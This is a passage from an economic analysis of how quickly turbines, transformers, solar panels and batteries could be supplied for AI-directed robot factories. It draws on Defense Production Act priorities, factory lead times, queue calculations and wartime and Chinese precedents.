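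The skeptical side of an earlier debate, Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, questioned more broadly whether growth models can be trusted so far outside the conditions economists have observed. The usual reply starts from a standard growth theory, in which output depends on capital, labor and ideas. Doubling capital and labor doubles output, and the added researchers raise it further by producing ideas that everyone can use at once. On this account, growth has stayed slow because nobody can manufacture workers. If AI and robots can do the work, every input can grow, and the theory predicts that growth will accelerate. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine objections to this argument and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive, but left physical bottlenecks as an open question.

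Binder's reply to the skeptics depends less on theory, because the input-output calculation uses existing production methods and needs no new ideas. Binder also argues that a few tasks robots can't do would matter little at first. If people still had to handle one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. This argument deals well with a shortage of labor but not with a shortage of transformers, because freed office workers can't wind coils without training and the factories have a limited number of ovens and test bays.

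Even so, the weak-link argument explains a slow start better than permanently slow growth. An economy short of electricity can put more of its output into building power plants, and solar plants built with present technology generate as much energy as it took to make them within one to three years. Skeptics who expect growth to stay slow need to identify a limit that money and robots can't remove, such as permission to build.

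Binder expects regulation to slow the buildout but not stop it, because any state or country that allowed robots would soon be much richer than its neighbors. This is a political judgment, and the input-output tables provide no evidence for it. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. A reader who posted it to the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. Growth would also depend heavily on how much people chose to reinvest. By Binder's figures, the doubling time would be 1.2 years if they reinvested all of the output and 2.2 years if they reinvested only a little over half. Americans today consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

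## Which delays superintelligent direction could shorten

Superintelligent direction would mainly shorten the time that orders spend waiting for studies, decisions and factory slots. An ordinary buyer could power a 1 GW factory complex with large gas turbines in a little over six years. That might fall to about 20 months with emergency priority, or to about a year with solar panels and batteries. These estimates apply only to the first complexes, because a mass buildout would need more equipment than existing factories can make. The planner would then have to wait for new furnaces, ovens, presses and trained workers.

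### Delays sorted by cause

The delays in the table are rough, and many of them overlap.

| Cause | Typical delay now | What better planning changes | What takes more machines or trained people | What physics or chemistry fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies and design | about 3 years for a power plant's grid studies, up to 3 months for a transformer design | nearly all of it | site surveys | almost nothing |
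| Waiting for a factory slot | 1–2 years for large transformers, about 3.5 for GE Vernova's turbines | who goes first | a shorter wait for everyone | nothing |
| Lack of factory capacity | 1–3 years to expand | output per machine and per worker | furnaces, presses, ovens, test bays, winders | little |
| Physical processes | weeks for a transformer, months for a turbine | idle time between steps | little | crystal growth, heat treatment, drying |
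| Transport and erection | 1–3 months for a transformer, 18 for a turbine | order of work, number of shifts | cranes, crews, heavy transport | weight limits, hardening of concrete |

Better planning could shorten studies and design the most. Software has already repeated in ten days a grid study that took almost two years. A single planner would also have no reason to file spare applications. Contracts can move faster too. When an Australian power station needed a new transformer in 2009, the manufacturer ABB specified it, passed the customer's factory audit and agreed on the commercial terms within two weeks of the first inquiry. ABB's sales manager said the deal would have been nearly impossible without an earlier memorandum of understanding between the companies. A government could sign such agreements with every manufacturer in advance.

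Fast software lets grid engineers check far more cases than they do now, which should reduce the risk that a hurried study misses a fault that blacks out a region. Factories can also have equipment that disconnects them from the grid in an emergency, as Texas already requires of new large customers.

Physical processes set a minimum time for manufacturing. A foundry that pulls a blade from the furnace too quickly gets stray crystals, and a transformer's paper insulation takes days to dry. Heating, slow cooling and similar steps probably account for two or three months of the year it takes to make a turbine rotor. The rest is handling, machining, inspection and waiting for the next machine.

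ABB removed much of this other time from the Australian order. It signed the contract on September 30, 2009, and the transformer was running in early January 2010. A unit of that size normally took ten months to leave the factory and two more to ship and install. But this transformer, at 60 MVA, was smaller than a large power transformer, and ABB could not have rushed every order this way. Faster work also raises the risk of hidden flaws. A planner could respond by inspecting and scrapping more parts, or by accepting machines that last five years instead of 30 if it expected to replace them soon.

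ABB flew the 75-ton transformer to Australia in a chartered Antonov cargo plane, and crews worked around the clock to install it during a ten-day outage. No aircraft can lift a 400-ton transformer, so the largest units would still travel by ship, barge and rail. Turbine installation could benefit more from extra shifts. Too many workers on one site get in each other's way, but assembling electrical and mechanical modules in a factory, as data center builders do, can avoid some of the crowding.

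### Taking equipment from other buyers

The quickest way to get a turbine is to take one that a factory is already building for someone else. In the United States, the main legal tool for doing this is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I lets the president require companies to fill some orders before others, and Title III lets the government pay for new production capacity, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. In March 2026 an executive order extended Title I powers over energy contracts to the Department of Energy. In an April determination, the president called the country's capacity to make transformers, power electronics and grid manufacturing equipment "dangerously limited" (Federal Register, 2026).

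Under the U.S. Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), a supplier must fill a rated order on its agreed terms even if this disrupts other customers' unrated orders. Programs of the highest national priority get a DX rating, which outranks the ordinary DO rating. The department can also seek an allocation, in which the government directly controls who receives the goods, but it treats this as an "extraordinary request" that must involve senior officials.

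By 1942, American military agencies had given top priority ratings to more orders than factories could fill, so a top rating no longer determined which order came first. The War Production Board, which managed the war economy, then adopted the Controlled Materials Plan. The plan gave each agency a fixed quantity of steel, copper and aluminum to divide among its projects. A superintelligent planner could allocate turbine slots and transformer ovens the same way, and could adjust the shares every day.

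Data centers accounted for 20 percent, or 23 GW, of the 116 GW of gas turbines that GE Vernova had under contract in July 2026. That is about the gas turbine capacity that twelve million robots would need in the high case. But GE Vernova will deliver those turbines over several years. It expects to make about 20 GW in 2027, so diverting the data centers' share would yield only about 4 GW that year.

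Power companies hold the other 80 percent. Power Magazine's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026) reports that GE Vernova has about 100 customers in 26 countries. Title I allows the US government to put domestic orders ahead of exports, so foreign utilities would probably lose their turbines first. In the US, the utilities losing turbines would be those that planned to replace old plants or serve growing cities.

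US ratings do not bind Siemens Energy's factories in Germany or Mitsubishi's in Japan, but their customers might sell their production slots for enough money. Together with GE Vernova and Ansaldo, these companies had about 247 GW in orders and reservations in mid-2026. The best-known resale carried a full premium of 46 percent. If a turbine costs roughly $600 per kilowatt, paying that premium on 23 GW of slots would cost about $6 billion, a very small expense for a government in an arms race.

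Ratings would cover fewer transformers, since American factories supply only a fifth of US demand for large units. CWIEME Berlin's *Should Transformer Component Manufacturers Expand Now?* (2026) estimates that North American plants can make about 70 GVA of large power transformers a year and are already running at 90 to 95 percent of that capacity. The high case for the robots would require 140 GVA of transformers of all sizes. If half of that were large units, they would use a full year of North American capacity, and utilities would have to seek replacements abroad when old transformers failed.

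A transformer built for one buyer may have the wrong voltages for another. A planner that has not yet chosen its factory sites can avoid much of this problem by choosing sites to suit the equipment.

### Taking power from data centers

Redirecting electricity is faster than redirecting equipment, because the power plants are already running. If US data center demand grows at a constant percentage rate from 22 GW in 2024 to the 74 GW forecast for 2030, it will reach about 49 GW in 2028. Running twelve million robots, making them and building their factories would take 2.8 to 11.3 GW, or 6 to 23 percent of that 2028 demand. The AI that controls the robots would take up to 9.6 GW more, but it could run on processors already installed in the data centers.

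This transfer might happen through the market, without a government order. Twelve million robots at a hypothetical $50,000 each would sell for $600 billion. In the high case, making them and their factories takes 5.3 GW, so each gigawatt would bring in about $113 billion a year. That is slightly more than the $100 billion that Holbrook and colleagues estimate for a gigawatt of AI computing, a figure near the top of the plausible range. An aluminum smelter earns only about $1.9 billion per gigawatt, so the robot maker would have to pay much more for its metal to keep the smelter's power from going to data centers.

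Diverting power from data centers to robot factories would reduce AI companies' revenue and the computing available for research and for the superintelligent planner. Giving up a quarter of that computing to start robot production might still be worthwhile. The factories would have to be near the data centers, ideally beside one whose substation they could share.

### More output from the same factories

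Manufacturers are already raising output through better planning. Mitsubishi used to assemble turbines in the order customers bought them. It now plans to build five to ten of the same model in a row, which saves time on changing tools, and it is introducing AI scheduling in factories that can have up to a million parts in production. The company became convinced that it could ship at least 30 percent more combined-cycle equipment by fiscal 2028, partly because of more than 1,000 proposals from its designers and factory staff. Siemens Energy expects much less from this approach. It hopes robotics, AI and other productivity measures at existing sites will yield perhaps one or two turbines beyond its announced expansion.

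Superintelligent managers would presumably find improvements that both companies have missed, but a simulation of transformer manufacturing suggests that the need to buy equipment would limit such gains. *Productivity and Bottleneck Analysis Through Fast Iterative Discrete-Event Simulation in Transformer Manufacturing* (Kato, Hu and Thiagarajan, 2025) describes the model, which the Hitachi researchers built and refined in nine hours. It quickly showed that adding one machine of a particular type would cut the simulated lead time by 110 hours, while adding workstations would not shorten it.

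A shortage of skilled workers also leaves some machines idle. *Supply chains under pressure* (Banovic 2026) reports that 45 percent of respondents to a 2024 transformer industry survey had unused capacity because they lacked workers. AI that monitors a trainee's work through camera glasses and corrects each step could put some of this capacity to use within months. Sensors can measure the winding tension that experienced workers may judge by feel and be unable to describe, and a camera can catch a misplaced strand before the next layer covers it. New workers would probably still be slower than experienced ones at first.

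Banovic also points out that each company sees only its own supply chain, so buyers order early and stockpile, which makes the shortage look worse. A planner with access to every order book could find duplicate orders and orders for equipment that customers don't need yet.

Better design can get around some shortages. According to CWIEME Berlin, factories that make small and medium power transformers use only about 55 percent of their capacity. At 90 percent they would make over 60 percent more transformers, so a planner could divide a factory complex's electrical load among many medium-sized transformers instead of a few large ones. This design would lose slightly more power and need more breakers.

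The parts that most often delay large transformers are bushings and on-load tap changers, which adjust the voltage while the transformer is running. A generator can adjust its own voltage, so its step-up transformer can often do without an on-load tap changer. High-voltage transformers need bushings, which few companies make. GE Vernova has agreed to buy one of these companies, Trench, and the deal should close in late 2027, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026).

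### The machines that make the equipment

A manufacturer whose machines are fully busy has to order more to raise output. Virginia Transformer (2025) said it would expand its large-transformer plant in Georgia with vertical winding machines, core-building machinery, new drying equipment and 400 more workers. It planned to finish in one year and raise output by about 70 percent, though at the groundbreaking it gave the increase as 50 percent. Either would be a large increase for one year.

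All stages of production have to grow together. Virginia Transformer doubled the drying capacity of its Roanoke plant by adding a second oven (*New VPD Oven at Roanoke Plant*), but CWIEME Berlin warns that high-voltage tests can create a queue even when other stages have spare capacity.

The lead times below are rough estimates for delivery and start-up.

| Machine | What it does | Estimated lead time | How a planner might manage without it |
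|---|---|---|---|
| Large winding machine | winds transformer coils | 9–15 months | run existing machines day and night |
| Vapor-phase oven | dries transformers | 12–18 months | dry some units with hot oil |
| High-voltage test equipment | tests insulation | 12–18 months | shorten tests and accept more failures |
| Vacuum casting furnace | makes single-crystal blades | 12–18 months | scrap fewer blades |
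| Very large forging press | shapes rotor disks | 3–5 years | weld rotors from smaller forgings |

Blade foundries can buy furnaces or build their own. *Consolidated Precision Products Orders Vacuum Furnace* (Foundry Management & Technology, September 2025) reports that CPP ordered a heat-treatment furnace for single-crystal blades from Seco/Warwick, its seventh vacuum furnace from that group. *Howmet Starts New Furnace to Supply Airfoil Production* (Foundry Management & Technology, 2006) reports that Alcoa, which then owned Howmet, built its own furnace for a plant in Michigan. Michael Pepper, the Howmet executive in charge, said the plant had raised its output by 30 percent in ten months with added furnaces and better methods.

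Further back in the supply chain, the machines are easier to get. Many companies make the steel vessels, pumps, heaters and controls that make up a vacuum furnace. A large press is harder to reproduce because it contains enormous castings and forgings of its own, but few turbine parts need the very largest presses. Supplies of castings and forgings can also improve quickly. Siemens Energy's chief executive said in August 2026 that they had been a major concern six to nine months earlier but had become much less of one.

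Manufacturers' fear of another bust is easier to remove than the wait for factory machinery. Title III of the Defense Production Act allows the government to promise to buy equipment and to finance factories. The Pentagon requested $30.4 billion for programs under the act in fiscal 2027, nearly 100 times what Congress provided for 2026. The full amount could pay for more than 60 transformer plants like Hitachi Energy's in Virginia. But if the government ordered 60 plants at once, the few companies that make the ovens and winding machines would have long queues.

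### How growth would shorten the turbine queue

GE Vernova's gas turbine backlog has kept growing while the company expands. In the first quarter of 2026, it signed 21 GW of new contracts and shipped 4 GW, according to DataCentreNews UK. Martucci (2026) reports in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* that the backlog rose from 100 to 116 GW in the second quarter. The company expects at least 130 GW by the end of the year, which its factories would take 6.5 years to deliver at 20 GW a year.

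The queue formula shows how faster growth would change the wait. If output stays level for d years and then grows at a rate g, a new order waits

W = d + ln(1 + g(B/m − d))/g

Here B is 130 GW, counting every reservation, and m is 20 GW a year. The last two columns assume that growth starts after one year, which is optimistic given the lead times for new machines.

| Growth rate g | Rise per year | Closest precedent | Wait if growth starts now (years) | Wait if growth starts in a year (years) | Output by then (GW a year) |
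|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | – | 6.5 | 6.5 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 11% | GE Vernova's own plan | 5.0 | 5.4 | 31 |
| 0.25 | 28% | China's power plant additions, 2020–2025 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 65% | Siemens Energy's medium turbines, 2025–2026 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 75 |
| 1 | 172% | US fighter planes, Second World War | 2.0 | 2.9 | 130 |
| 2 | 639% | none for heavy equipment | 1.3 | 2.2 | 240 |

Siemens Energy expected to raise its capacity for medium-sized turbines by 60 percent, from about 50 units in fiscal 2025 to 80 in fiscal 2026. It plans to raise its capacity for large turbines by 43 percent in the following year, from roughly 35 units to 50. A superintelligent planner with unlimited money could plausibly sustain such growth for several years, but GE Vernova alone would then have to make more turbines than the whole world makes today.

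The wartime growth rate of fighter plane production seems the most one could reasonably expect for gas turbines. Aircraft factories had help from car makers, who could convert whole plants, but almost no idle factory can cast single-crystal turbine blades. Even if all the world's turbine makers kept their present output of 67 GW for a year and then grew at g = 1, they would make about 500 GW of gas turbines in three years, less than the 560 GW needed to double US electricity generation.

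### Earlier accelerations

Governments and companies have sometimes added energy supply far faster than usual. In the best-documented cases, they used equipment, designs or spare capacity they already had.

| Case | Size | Time | What was ready beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| US utilities, 1940–1944 | capacity up from 40 to 49 GW, output up about 60% | 4 years | underused power plants |
| Douglas Dam, Tennessee, 1942–1943 | about 60 MW at first | 12.5 months to build the dam | design, crews and machinery from Cherokee Dam |
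| Grand Coulee Dam, 1943 | 150 MW from two added generators | not comparable | generators built for Shasta Dam |
| Wilhelmshaven gas terminal, 2022 | 5 billion cubic meters of gas a year | 7.5 months | a ship, an existing jetty site and a gas network |
| Hornsdale battery, Australia, 2017 | 100 MW, 129 MWh | 5 months from Tesla's selection | battery cells and a wind farm's substation |
| China, 2025 | about 540 GW | 1 year | the world's largest equipment industry |

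American utilities met most of the wartime increase in demand by using their plants more. Average output rose from about 41 percent of capacity in 1940 to 53 percent in 1944. Neighboring utilities shared power, and Congress put the country on year-round daylight saving time. The War Production Board also chose which projects would get materials, and it halted Davis Dam on the Colorado River in 1942. Engineers took two 75 MW generators intended for Shasta Dam in California and installed them at Grand Coulee in Washington State, where they could supply power to war industry sooner.

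Germany started driving piles for its first liquefied gas terminal on May 5, 2022, and opened it on December 17. A new law sped up the work by letting officials skip the usual environmental assessment. It also helped that the most complicated equipment, which turns the liquid back into gas, was already on a ship built in 2018 that the government could charter. The gas could run roughly 3 GW of efficient power plants. European buyers obtained it and other cargoes by outbidding poorer importers such as Pakistan and Bangladesh, where fuel shortages contributed to blackouts. A government that bought up turbines or panels for robot factories might do similar harm.

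Elon Musk promised to finish the Hornsdale battery within 100 days of signing the contract or supply it for free. Tesla started the battery on December 1, 2017, about two months after the grid agreement, but it had installed roughly half of the equipment before the 100-day period began. The battery used cells from Samsung, so Tesla did not have to expand its own cell production.

China's record is the best evidence that fast construction can work on a national scale. Builders connected 93 GW of solar power in May 2025, rushing to finish before less generous pricing rules took effect. Many of those projects had been under way for months, and the factories that supplied them took two decades to build up. China's total annual additions of generating capacity grew from about 190 GW in 2020 to 540 GW in 2025, or 23 percent a year. The 2025 additions included 434 GW of wind and solar power, which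 would produce an average of only about 70 GW because of nights and calm weather.

None of these projects had superintelligent managers. Such managers could have found stocks and substitutes faster, but only if they existed. A planner preparing for a buildout in 2028 might therefore gain more from stockpiling transformers, bushings and batteries than from better scheduling later.

### Three schedules for a 1 GW factory complex

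The example is an American complex on a new site that needs a steady 1 GW and has no grid connection. The gas versions use a 1.7 GW combined-cycle plant with three large gas turbines, which can carry the load with one turbine out of service. The solar version uses Ember's Las Vegas design of 6 GW of panels and 17 GWh of batteries. Durations are in months, and "e" marks an estimate.

| Step | Ordinary purchasing, gas | Emergency priority, gas | Solar, batteries and power electronics |
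|---|---|---|---|
| Studies, site selection and permits | 24e | 2e | 2e |
| Turbines, or panels and batteries | 58e | 3e if redirected, 15e if newly made | 4e |
| Transformers | 33 | 8e | 4e, medium voltage |
| High-voltage breakers | 24–36 | 6e | none |
| Gas pipeline | 19 | 9e | none |
| Site works | 12e | 6e | 2e for the first blocks |
| Installation and commissioning | 18 | 12e | 8e |
| Factory buildings and machinery | 24e | 12e | 12e |
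| Order to full power | 76e | 20e, or 27e with new turbines | 12e |

In the ordinary case, the turbine order takes 58 months and installation another 18, and everything else fits inside those 76 months. A buyer in a hurry could install piston engines instead, as data center developers do, and have power years sooner, but one complex would use roughly a third of INNIO's 2025 output.

Emergency priority removes most of the wait for turbines, so the completion date then depends on site preparation and installation. The planner spends two months choosing the site, six preparing it and 12 installing the plant, for a total of 20 months. Redirected turbines arrive well before the foundations are ready, so getting them sooner would not help. If no suitable turbines are close to completion, the factory needs about 15 months to make new ones, and the total rises to 27 months. In both cases, the gas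 turbines could start supplying power some months before the steam equipment is ready.

The 12 months for installation is the least certain figure in this schedule. GE Vernova's 18 months reflects ordinary shifts and a shortage of contractors, which a government could relieve by moving crews from other sites. Commissioning also reveals faults nobody planned for. A planner could keep spare parts and specialists on site, but a damaged rotor might still delay full power by most of a year. If installation took the usual 18 months, the complex would have full power after 26 months with redirected turbines or 33 with new ones.

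The solar design is faster because it consists of about 250 nearly identical blocks. Workers can connect the first blocks after about five months (e), while other crews are still preparing ground for the last ones, so part of the factory can start early. The complex also avoids the wait for large transformers and high-voltage breakers, but in cloudy weather it would need to run backup engines or pause.

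A similar project in Abu Dhabi suggests that 12 months is ambitious. The energy company Masdar and the utility EWEC announced in January 2025 that they would build 5.2 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries to supply a steady 1 GW, and they planned to start operating in 2027. Finishing in a year would take an unusually large workforce. At roughly one to two worker-years per megawatt of panels, installing 6 GW in eight months would take 9,000 to 18,000 people. Much of the work is repetitive, which suits newly trained workers and eventually robots, but building 50 complexes at once could take close to a million people.

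The designs differ more in how many complexes they could supply than in their schedules. Each gas-powered complex needs about 1.1 GW of gas turbines, so GE Vernova's present output would be enough for 18 complexes a year and the whole world's output for about 60, with nothing left for other buyers. At full capacity, the world's panel factories could supply about 200 complexes a year, and so could its battery factories. Roughly half of the panel capacity is idle, so almost 100 complexes could be supplied without taking panels from existing customers. Using only panels assembled in the United States, however, an American planner could supply about ten complexes a year, fewer than with GE Vernova's turbines.
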